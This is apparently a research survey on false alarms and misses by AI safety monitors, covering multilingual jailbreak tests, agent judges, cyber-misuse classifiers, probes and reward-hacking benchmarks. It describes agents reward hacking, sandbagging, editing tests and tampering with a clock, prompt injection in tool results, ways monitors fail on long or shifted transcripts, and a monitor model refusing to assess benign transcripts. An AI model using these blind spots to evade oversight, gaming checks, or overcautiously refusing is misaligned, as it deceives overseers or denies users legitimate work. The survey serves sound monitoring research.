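Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and a prompt has α = 1 and every other term at zero. The model refuses the prompt with probability σ(2), or 88%. If a language adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the probability falls to 82%. If this prompt is also harder in that language by a further 1.5, the probability falls to 50%. A developer who saw only the 50% might conclude that the model was bad at the language, when most of the drop came from that one prompt.

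Separating the language effect γ from the prompt-specific effects τ requires further assumptions. If every prompt is harder by 0.5 in Swahili, this could be one language effect or hundreds of identical prompt effects. The team therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their τ values close to zero, and assumed that most of the other τ values were small.

One study tested 16 chat models on 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages. Most of the models ran at several randomness settings, which made 61 configurations in total, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times. Twenty-two of the 61 were least safe in English, although researchers had expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data. These 22 included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the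 Bengali ones. Failure to understand the language was too rare to explain the difference.

Prompt-specific effects were most common in the languages with the fewest resources. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the chosen 40 were harder than the language's general effect could explain, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. These effects were concentrated in subjects such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of their variation, although bad translations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

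The study measures misses but not false positives, because it treats every refusal as correct. Some of those refusals may be false alarms. The team used GPT-5.2 to rate the 315 prompts, and it classified 45 as benign or mostly harmless. Native speakers pointed out one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

Researchers could use the same equation to describe a monitor's false positives by fitting it to honest transcripts and replacing "safe" with "not flagged". The results would show whether the monitor flags Hindi work too often across all tasks or only in some areas, such as security.

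### AI judges of agents

Monitors of agents have to follow a series of actions as well as read a request. The best evidence on how language affects this comes from a joint test by government AI safety institutes and other public bodies. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two agents attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

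The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were ordinary jobs in which a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, or jobs an agent could easily do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Human annotators and two AI judges marked each run pass or fail.

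The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language. The smaller one, whose developer supports only English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. With 156 runs, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Small differences between languages could therefore be chance, but a range from 15% to 36% is too wide to be mostly chance.

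In most languages, the two judges were more lenient than the annotators, so they leaned towards misses. They sometimes classified a malicious task as innocent, or passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the annotators and leaned towards false alarms.

The leniency doesn't show that the judges had low false positive rates. The annotators passed about 46% of one agent's runs and 23% of the other's, so roughly two-thirds of all runs were fails. A judge that misjudged a quarter of the fails and a quarter of the passes would make about 16 lenient errors and 9 strict ones in every 100 runs. On a company's real traffic, where nearly all work is honest, the same judge would flag about a quarter of the work, and almost all of its errors would be false alarms.

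The strictness in Mandarin is also hard to interpret. An agent could fail for refusing a harmless task or for being unable to use its tools, so not every strict verdict was for misbehaviour. Different institutes labelled different languages, and annotators varied in how readily they marked a run as impossible to assess, which excluded it from the count. The Mandarin annotators may have been more lenient than those working in other languages.

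AI judges seem to agree with people more often about chat answers than about agents. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which the same network tested chat models in ten languages and found an AI judge promising as a first evaluator, though people still had to check subtle cases. Seah and colleagues report more disagreement over agents than in that exercise, but the models and tasks were different. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used for chat answers agreed with one human evaluator on 93% of a sample and with the other on 97%.

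### From prompts to transcripts

Of these studies, only the joint agent exercise used agents' transcripts, and its main measure combines false positives and false negatives. The separate rates for HaloGuard and BabelSafe come from prompts and short texts. They are good evidence that a classifier's errors can depend on language, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own monitor will flag honest work by an agent with a Hindi-speaking user.

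That rate could be lower than the guard models' results suggest, because much of a transcript may be code, commands and English tool output. The agent may also answer in a different language from the user's. In the joint exercise, one agent nearly always answered in the language of the task, while the other did so only about half the time when the task was in Telugu. But text that mixes languages has its own risks. HaloGuard's developers say their training data covers it only partly, because each translated prompt is in a single language.

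HaloGuard's task also differs from an agent monitor's, because HaloGuard checks whether a user's request is harmful and does not inspect an agent's tool calls. An agent monitor has to judge whether an action was acceptable, which often depends on what the user allowed. A command that deletes a folder is the same whatever language the user speaks, but the message that permits or forbids it may be in Thai. If the monitor misreads that message, it could flag a deletion the user asked for or let through one the user forbade.

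## False alarms across kinds of task

Some jobs consist largely of actions that would be misbehaviour if nobody had asked for them. A monitor may therefore flag honest work in these jobs more often than in others, whatever language the user writes in.

### Honest work that looks like misbehaviour

Security testing is the clearest example of legitimate work that looks like an attack. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and the testers guess passwords, exploit software flaws and move from one machine to the next, as an intruder would. In its account of what the security classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should block, Anthropic calls such work high-risk because it is designed to imitate attacks. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it, and the transcript may not show either.

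System administrators delete old logs to free disk space, which can look like an intruder deleting logs to hide their tracks. Administrators also stop programs, change file permissions and open configuration files that contain passwords. AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, gives changing a file's permissions as an example of a violation. The change is a violation if the agent had no authority to make it, but it is also a routine request, and the request may be in a support ticket that the monitor is never given.

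A monitor can flag a biology request because of its subject alone. A researcher who wants to block a toxin has to study how it works, so a legitimate request shares much of its vocabulary with a dangerous one. The trade publication SC Media reports that users of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 complained about blocked requests in computational structural biology, which uses software to study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

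Debugging can cause false alarms when the fault is in a test. Suppose a test expects a shop's checkout to charge 19 euros, but the price has gone up to 20. The legitimate fix is to change the 19 to 20 in the test. An agent that cannot get its code to work might make the same kind of edit to a correct test so that the wrong answer passes. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, lists test modification among the ways an agent can game its measure of success.

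A better monitor would help with some of these cases, for example by noticing a message about the new price. But no monitor can work out from a transcript that a manager approved a penetration test by telephone, so that fact has to be supplied as an input.

### Misreadings and wide policies

A classifier that blocks honest work may have misread the case, or it may have correctly applied a policy that covers too much. Anthropic's security classifiers, which look for misuse by users, show the difference. The company sorts security work into four classes:

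- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and developing exploits. Anthropic accepts that this is part of security professionals' daily work, but intends to block it in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction".
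- Benign use, such as debugging, managing networks and reverse engineering malware, which the classifiers should allow.

Blocking an administrator from configuring a firewall is a false alarm by Anthropic's own standard, but blocking a penetration tester from writing an exploit is not, because Anthropic wanted the classifier to do that.

Anthropic also builds in a "safety margin". A request must look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic accepts that this blocks some benign requests. A classifier could correctly judge that a request is probably harmless and still block it. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

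The false positive rate depends on whether blocking an honest request that the policy forbids counts as a mistake. Suppose a company's security staff make 1,000 honest requests and a classifier blocks 100 of them. Seventy are requests for exploits, which the policy forbids, and 30 are requests to fix known bugs. As a share of all honest requests, the false positive rate is 10%. If the developer counts only mistakes under its own policy, the rate is 30 out of the 930 requests the policy allows, or 3.2%. Both figures are correct, but the staff lose time on all 100 blocked requests.

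The remedy also depends on the cause. More training on the policy would help with the 30 bug fixes, but it would make the classifier block the 70 exploits more consistently. The developer can allow those only by changing the rule or exempting particular people. A developer can find out which problem it has by giving a sample of flagged honest requests to a reviewer who knows the written policy. If the reviewer would also have blocked a request, the policy is the cause.

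Anthropic has responded mainly by making exceptions. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. In October 2026 the company replaced its single level of access with three tiers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, while organisations can also apply for Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and attest to their own security controls, which gives Anthropic the information about authorisation that a transcript lacks.

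Everyone else can still use the generally available models to review code, find weaknesses in their own software and patch known ones. The company warns that its classifiers may interrupt other work, including malware analysis. The benign list for Fable 5 includes reverse engineering malware, so by that standard at least some of those interruptions would be errors.

Verifying users does not eliminate false positives either. In an email about the programme, Anthropic (2026) tells approved users that they may still get false positives on approved work, and gives them a form for reporting blocks to its staff. SC Media's report includes complaints that the classifier failed to recognise approved users who accessed the model through its API.

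The complaints show which kinds of honest work the Opus 4.7 classifier blocked, but not how often. In April 2026, users filed more than 30 reports about blocks on seemingly harmless content in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The blocked content included security teaching material, ordinary software development and prompts in Russian. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes a similar block when someone asked Claude Code about a worm that targeted it. Nobody can calculate false positive rates from such reports without knowing the number of honest requests in each field. People who know the rules and depend on the tool are also more likely to complain.

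A company that monitors its own agents has an advantage over one that serves outside customers, because it knows which tasks it assigned. It could tell the monitor that a particular agent is allowed to attack a particular test server until Friday. Such a permission should be narrow, since a misaligned agent doing security work would also have it.

### False alarms by category in AutoMonitor-Bench

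In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues divided the pairs of misbehaving and honest answers into three categories, so false alarms can be compared across kinds of misbehaviour. They built each category differently.

Safety and permission violations include insecure code and harmful answers. The insecure code is paired with secure programs for the same job, and the harmful answers are paired with answers that people had preferred. Sycophancy and bias covers cases where a hint in the prompt, such as "I'm certain that the answer is D", led a model to abandon a correct answer. Specification gaming covers responses that exploit a loophole in how the work will be judged. For example, one prompt reveals that an automatic reviewer reads the author's notes and can be influenced through them.

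The table gives the results for four of the 22 monitors when the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

| Monitor | Safety: false positives | Safety: misses | Sycophancy: false positives | Sycophancy: misses | Gaming: false positives | Gaming: misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 49% | 25% | 29% | 50% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 1% | 21% | 33% | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 6% | 18% | 24% | 55% | 21% |
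| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 14% | 14% | 49% | 47% | 38% |

All four monitors flagged honest answers least often in the sycophancy category, and three flagged them most often in the gaming category. One likely reason is that the gaming prompts describe the loophole, so even an honest response comes with text about fooling a reviewer or earning a bonus. To avoid a false alarm, the monitor has to detect that the model did not exploit the loophole.

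This pattern arises partly because the monitors raise alarms less readily for sycophancy, as their many misses in that category show. But they were also worse at telling gaming from honest work. An alarm from one of these four monitors raises the odds that misbehaviour occurred by a factor of 2.8 to 4.2 in the sycophancy category, but only 1.3 to 1.6 in the gaming category.

Asking the monitor to quote evidence raised the false positive rate on safety cases from 47% to 69% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 40% to 66% for Gemini, though Qwen3-14B's rate fell slightly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages a monitor to over-interpret text that is easy to quote, which is common in honest security work.

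These rates are far too high for daily use, but they probably overstate how often a current monitor would flag ordinary work, because the four models are cheap ones from 2024 and 2025 and most honest tasks do not include an invitation to cheat. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may also be correct. In the pairs of answers to harmful requests, the "benign" answer is the one that people preferred, and it may still be harmful.

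### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and colleagues also split the categories by type of task for a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after they fine-tuned it. The training data covered safety violations and sycophancy but not specification gaming.

| Test cases | False positives before | False positives after | Misses before | Misses after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 29% | 2% | 59% | 0% |
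| Answers to harmful requests | 51% | 17% | 17% | 12% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 5% | 16% | 54% | 17% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 6% | 25% | 62% | 17% |
| Gaming, code | 35% | 7% | 49% | 70% |
| Gaming, questions | 11% | 2% | 33% | 35% |

Before training, the model flagged honest code in the gaming category about three times as often as honest answers to questions. In the safety category, it flagged honest answers more often than honest code. A developer would therefore have to look at combinations of task type and category to find which honest work is flagged most often, since neither alone identifies it.

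Training almost eliminated errors on insecure code, the clearest case of learning from similar examples. It also changed which group was falsely flagged most often, from honest answers to harmful requests to honest reasoning in the sycophancy category, where the rate had been only 6% before training. A developer who measured the groups only before training would not have known that the sycophancy category now needed the most attention.

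The result for gaming in code is less bad than the rise in misses suggests. The trained model missed 70% of it, up from 49%, but it also flagged only 7% of honest code, down from 35%. An alarm now multiplied the odds of gaming by about 4.3, up from 1.5. The model had never been shown this kind of misbehaviour, and after training it raised fewer alarms, but they were more trustworthy.

The choice of training examples can also shift a monitor's errors from misses to false alarms. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model only on sycophancy in question answering, it missed at most 21% of misbehaviour in any group but flagged between 64% and 93% of honest cases. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, also failed to transfer what it had learned to gaming in code. After training on the full dataset, it missed 78% of those cases, up from 43% before training.

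Quan and colleagues found somewhat better transfer within reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small model on five of six datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. On average, the chance that a reward hack scored higher than an honest case rose from 86% to 90%. It improved for five of the datasets but fell from 87% to 73% for the other, a collection of short language and coding tasks. Training on free-form answers lowered the model's ranking accuracy on multiple-choice questions to slightly worse than chance.

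### Reward hacking in agents' work

AutoMonitor-Bench consists mostly of answers and short programs. The evaluation organisation METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of longer work by agents. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR's monitors are language models that rate each transcript from 0 to 10.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors detected 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. METR chose 5% because its staff could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. It calculated the results only on transcripts that people had checked. These included 1,014 honest transcripts, so a 5% rate means about 50 false alarms, which could all come from a few of the dataset's 86 families of related tasks.

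The detection rates are uncertain and probably too high. METR had only 103 examples of reward hacking that models produced unprompted. It found some by searching for words such as "hack", "exploit" and "patch", so cheating without such words was less likely to enter the dataset. Nearly all the sandbagging examples came from instructing a model to sandbag, and METR says these examples were often obvious.

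Even so, the monitors missed some blatant cases. In one, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the clock so that the program seemed to run a thousand times faster, and the monitor gave it a score of 0. Software developers also replace the clock for honest reasons, for example to test what a program does at midnight without waiting until then. A monitor that flagged every such change would catch this agent, but it would also flag the people and agents who write those tests.

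Sandbagging is similarly hard to distinguish from honest failure. One agent gave up after using about half of its token budget, on a task that other models and people had completed. METR records such behaviour as worth investigating, but stresses that the reason for it may be entirely benign. An agent that is bad at one kind of task will give up on it more often, so a sandbagging monitor could flag that kind of task more than others.

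RH-Detect compares how the same monitors perform on MALT and on other material. Quan and colleagues gave six inexpensive models 5,021 cases from six datasets and flagged every case that a model rated at least 50% likely to involve reward hacking. Even with the same threshold, and before separating the cases by kind of task, false positive rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

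Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain transcripts of coding agents using tools over many turns. The four strongest monitors that Quan and colleagues tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others. Most of that loss came from misses, with detection rates falling by 24.7 to 28.4 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases not flagged, fell by 11.0 to 16.1 points. These ranges imply that none of the four monitors' false positive rates rose by more than about 7.5 points.

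GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, must have flagged honest agents much less often than honest answers in the other datasets. It was 9.4 points more accurate on the agents' transcripts, even though it detected a smaller share of the reward hacking in them.

The comparison cannot show why monitors are less accurate on agents' transcripts, because these transcripts are longer than the other cases and also differ in format, type of cheating and who labelled them.

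### One alarm budget on four benchmarks

Overseers may want to allow the same rate of false alarms in every kind of task. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four agent benchmarks and measured the effect on detection. Its monitor predicts whether an agent will fail its task, not whether it is misbehaving. A false alarm here is a warning about a run that went on to succeed, and recall is the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged before they ended.

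The monitor is a small neural network that updates a risk score after each of the agent's steps. Huang and colleagues trained separate versions to predict failure within a few steps, within a few dozen, or at any later point. For each version and benchmark, they recorded the highest score each successful run in a calibration set reached. They then set the threshold so that at most about 10% of those runs would have set off an alarm.

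Recall, the share of failures detected, varied widely between benchmarks under the same false alarm budget. Averaged over the different versions, it was 93.0% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service agents, and about 90% on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. It was 62% on SkillsBench, a collection of varied tasks, and 56.1% on WebArena, where agents use websites. The actual false alarm rates differed much less, averaging 7.8% on WebArena and 11.7% on τ²-Bench.

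Huang and colleagues also built a simplified version that is easier to inspect. It sorts everything an agent has done so far into one of a few states, each with a fixed risk score. On WebArena this version never raised an alarm, so its false alarm rate and recall were both zero.

The simplified version could not flag any run on WebArena because it had few possible scores and a strict false alarm budget. WebArena had 136 successful runs for calibration, and the rule allowed at most 12 to score above the threshold. But at least 15, and in some versions as many as 62, had passed through the highest-risk state. Any threshold low enough to flag that state would have exceeded the budget, so the rule set the threshold above every score the monitor could give. The full version avoided this problem because almost every run had a different highest score. The simplified version still ranked risks nearly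 as well as the full one, retaining 90% to 97% of its score on a standard measure.

Monitors based on language models could have the same problem. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If a monitor gives the maximum score of 10 to 8% of honest security transcripts, no threshold can lower its false positive rate on security work to 5% without stopping it from flagging any security transcripts. Its developers would need finer scores, or a monitor that better separates honest transcripts from dishonest ones.

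PrefixGuard's rates should not be applied to monitors for misbehaviour, because an agent's success or failure at a task does not establish whether it was honest. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs from the retail part of τ²-Bench against five rules, such as not cancelling an order that is too far along. Twenty-one of the runs, or 7.9%, broke at least one rule. The main test would have counted a warning about any of those runs as a false alarm, although a reviewer might have found it useful.

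## Long transcripts and changed conditions

A monitor that scores an agent after every step can raise a false alarm at each one, so long tasks can have a high false positive rate even if nothing about the work looks suspicious.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each honest step with probability p, and the steps are independent. It lets one step pass with probability 1 − p, and all n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it flags the task at least once is therefore:

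P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how a false positive rate of 5% per step adds up over a task. At that rate, a monitor flags 22.6% of honest tasks with 5 steps, 40.1% of those with 10, and 64.2% of those with 20. To flag only 5% of honest 20-step tasks, it would need a rate of about 0.26% per step.

An agent's steps are rarely independent. If the monitor reacts to a folder name that appears in every step, it will flag either all the steps of a task or none, and the task's false positive rate equals the rate per step, p. At the other extreme, no task of n steps has more than one false alarm, and the rate is n × p. So the rate for a whole task lies between p and n × p, with a ceiling of 100%. For 10 steps at 5% each, that is anywhere from 5% to 50%. Overseers can't narrow this range using the rate per step alone, so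 they have to count false alarms on whole tasks.

One recent probe falls well inside the range. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for detecting users who seek help with cyberattacks. They divided transcripts into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in harmless transcripts. The paper's figures imply about 13 chunks per harmless transcript, so if false alarms were independent, the probe would have flagged up to about 10% of these transcripts. It flagged 5.4%, with an average of about two flagged chunks in each.

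The effect of length also depends on how a monitor combines its scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on harmless coding requests. They also padded requests from the same set with code until the average prompt had more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each probe kept the same threshold for short and long prompts.

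| How the probe combines scores | False positives, short | False positives, long | Misses, long attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The first probe missed nearly all the attacks because it averages scores across the prompt, and an attack that takes up a few lines of a very long prompt hardly changes the average. Using the maximum score makes false alarms more likely as the prompt gets longer, because the maximum can only rise and a few odd tokens among 900,000 are enough to set off an alarm. The last probe did well on both measures, probably because it needs several suspicious tokens close together to raise an alarm. The probes also differ in other ways, so the method of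 combining scores may not explain the whole difference.

All four probes were trained only on short prompts. Another probe, trained on long prompts, had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a miss rate of 1.3%, but training it cost 22 times as much.

Developers can account for the repeated chances of a false alarm by setting the threshold on whole transcripts. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a safe transcript as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold, and choose a threshold that keeps the share of such transcripts below a limit. This simple method kept false alarms within the limit in tests on mathematical solutions and conversations. PrefixGuard similarly calibrates on each run's highest score.

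A limit on the overall false positive rate applies to the average transcript, so long ones can still have a much higher rate. Suppose 90% of honest tasks take 5 steps, 10% take 50, and each step has the same independent chance of being flagged. A threshold that flags 5% of all these tasks would flag about 2.8% of the short ones and 25% of the long ones. The long tasks would then produce about half of the false alarms.

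### Monitors that read the whole transcript

A language model can avoid these repeated chances by reading a transcript once and giving it a single score, but the length may still affect that score. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this with an agent that reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends, and then pays them. They padded the transcripts with extra email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted one of four violations:

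- a payment to an address that differs by one letter from the right one
- a payment to the wrong person, when the user had named only a role
- a large forbidden payment split into several small ones
- a payment that breaks a restriction set by the user

Each malicious transcript had a benign counterpart without the violation. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5. The models received the agent's tool calls and the results, but not its private reasoning.

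The main measure is the suspicion gap, which is the average score of malicious transcripts minus the average score of benign ones. If both average 4, the gap is zero, and moving the threshold is unlikely to help.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank as transcripts grew longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. The paper reports that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign transcripts higher scores than malicious ones. It attributes this to monitors losing track of long transcripts and scoring them as suspicious by default.

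The padding may also be responsible. Under the monitor's instructions, reading available information is never suspicious, but its scoring guide listed information gathering with no apparent purpose as a reason to give a score of 4. Irrelevant searches fit that description well. For three of the four violations, padding made up more than half of the longest transcripts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of length and aimless activity, although real agents also run into dead ends on long tasks.

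The team's remedy has two stages. In the first, a model reads the whole transcript and extracts the relevant facts into a short record, called a ledger. For the fourth violation, the ledger would quote the user's restriction and describe the payment the agent made. In the second stage, a model reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this kept the gap for Sonnet 4.5 above 1.5 for most of the violations.

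The comparison favours the ledger because the team wrote a separate first-stage prompt for each violation. For one violation, the first stage had instructions to check the recipient of a payment, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. Three of the four prompts also required a pass or fail verdict, so the second stage did not have to judge the facts from scratch. A real overseer doesn't know in advance which violation to look for, and running a separate check for each possibility would give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, much as extra steps do.

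The ledger's neutral record sometimes hid the fact that a pattern of split payments was malicious. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the more complex violations.

As an ordinary monitor, Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess between 80% and 100% of the split-payment transcripts, depending on their length, apparently because it treated the request as one for help with money laundering. The neutral first-stage prompt prevented these refusals. But the second stage is instructed to give the maximum score to any ledger that contains a refusal, so a first-stage model that refused to read honest security work would cause a false alarm.

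Long transcripts don't cause false positives in every language model. Alfano and colleagues ran three newer models on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, each model flagged at most 0.09% of these sessions. The models had a detailed policy on cyberattacks, and their thresholds were set on labelled transcripts, which may have helped. Ordinary coding is also an easy case for a monitor that looks only for cyberattacks.

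### Four kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a monitor and the cases it processes in deployment. It can change the monitor's false positive rate, its precision, or both.

The simplest change in conditions is a new mix of tasks. A company whose agents used to build websites might start giving them security audits or much longer jobs. In the example with tasks of 5 and 50 steps, raising the share of long tasks from 10% to 30% would increase the average false positive rate from 5% to about 9.4%.

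The false positive rate of Alfano and colleagues' probe varied widely with the kind of work. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless transcripts from the team's own simulations, 6.9% from real use and 19.3% from the security company Gray Swan. The last figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points. In the ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56% at the same threshold.

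Some new tasks differ so much from the training data that the monitor can no longer detect its target. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data.

A new agent model can also change the monitor's scores. Suppose the old agent explained each command before running it, while its replacement runs the same commands without comment. A monitor that had learned to treat explanations as a sign of innocence would flag honest work more often.

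Researchers often measure such effects with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ × P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the monitor's score for a case of misbehaviour and S₀ is its score for an honest case. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every case of misbehaviour above every honest case has an AUROC of 1.

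Activation probes are at particular risk when a model is updated, because the update can change the activations they read. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and left the probes unchanged while updating the models. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely did little harm to the probes, but after fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the test combinations, depending on the method.

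Some types of probe were more fragile than others. Across all the updates, probes that detect private information had losses of that size in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that predict whether a model will refuse. Most of the lost information was still in the activations, in a slightly different form. In a smaller follow-up test, Duan realigned the activations without new labels, and this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it.

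A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable false positive rate. If an update added one point to every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but more of the honest cases would cross the old threshold. After an update, developers therefore need to check both the threshold and the ranking.

The base rate of misbehaviour can change while the monitor's error rates stay the same. Suppose developers fix the fault that led an agent to cheat on tests, and misbehaviour falls from one transcript in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the monitor detects 80% of misbehaviour and flags 1% of honest work, the share of alarms that are real falls from about one in 14 to about one in 126.

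When a policy changes, the right answers can change even if the transcripts and scores stay the same. Suppose a company forbids its agents to install software without asking, and then drops the rule. If 2% of honest tasks involve doing this and the monitor still flags nearly all of them, its false positive rate rises by almost two percentage points on the day of the change. If the company made its rules stricter instead, the monitor would miss some of the new violations. A prompted monitor may need only new instructions, but a probe like the one Alfano and colleagues built has learned one fixed policy, so its developers would have to retrain it.

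### When a calibrated threshold fails

Even a modest change of tasks may make a threshold unreliable. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. Just after a small Qwen model had read such a result, the monitors predicted whether it would obey the hidden instruction. One of the three main monitors used the visible text, one used the model's activations, and one used both.

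The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts, and as a detection if it flagged any of its unsafe ones. A case with both kinds of attempt could count as both.

Gao set each monitor's threshold on 100 cases with safe attempts, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. To leave a margin for chance, Gao used the fifth-highest score as the threshold, so only about 5% of new cases should have exceeded it. On the test cases, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 (18.7%), and the other two monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%).

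If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The test used different user tasks, but the agent, the monitors and the benchmark were the same.

A fourth monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, shows that AUROC can be misleading. It ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at its 5% setting and four at its 10% setting. It raised no false alarms at either setting.

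AUROC depends on how every honest case scores against every case of misbehaviour, while a strict threshold depends on the few honest cases with the highest scores. Suppose a monitor scores 100 honest cases and 10 cases of misbehaviour. If 92 honest cases score below all the misbehaviour and 8 score above all of it, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms has to be above at least three of those eight honest cases, and therefore above every case of misbehaviour, so the monitor would catch none of it.

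A probe can improve in use while its AUROC falls. In another test, Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, this time emphasizing low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data.

False alarms on AgentDojo were also concentrated in one of its four suites, or groups of related tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 14.3% in the suite for the messaging service Slack, compared with 2.7% overall. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack. Two alarms placed at random would land in the same suite about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. All the correct detections at that setting were also in Slack, which makes it more likely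 that scores there were generally higher.

The study also included only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it used only one small agent and one kind of attack. The 95% interval for the activation monitor's false positive rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, so the rate was probably above the 10% limit, but perhaps not by much.

The result also depends on counting ten attempts as one case. When Gao used only the first attempt and reset the thresholds, the false positive rate was 8.8% for the text-based monitor and 11.8% for the combined monitor. Only 34 cases had a safe first attempt, so these rates represent three and four false alarms. Activation probes stayed within the 10% limit in two of Gao's other tests, on high-stakes requests and refusals. A calibrated threshold can therefore work, but its false positive rate in testing does not reliably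 predict its rate on new tasks.

### Noticing drift in use

Drift is a change in a monitor's error rates after deployment. The easiest sign to track is the share of transcripts the monitor flags, because measuring it requires no labels. When nearly all work is honest, this share is close to the false positive rate, so a jump from 1% to 3% probably means more false alarms. It could also mean that an agent has started to misbehave. Telling the two apart requires reading some of the flagged transcripts.

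Reading enough transcripts takes time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the work by combining a few human labels with many from an AI. Their method gives each case a loss between 0 and 1 and tracks the average. To follow false alarms, an overseer could set the loss to 1 if the monitor flags an honest transcript and 0 otherwise. The average then nearly equals the false positive rate if misbehaviour is rare.

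At each time step, people label n cases, and an AI labels those same cases and N others. The estimate is:

R = η × A + H − η × B

- A is the average loss on the N other cases, according to the AI.
- H is the average loss on the n cases, according to people.
- B is the average loss on the same n cases, according to the AI.
- η sets how much the estimate relies on the AI. The method chooses it from earlier data.

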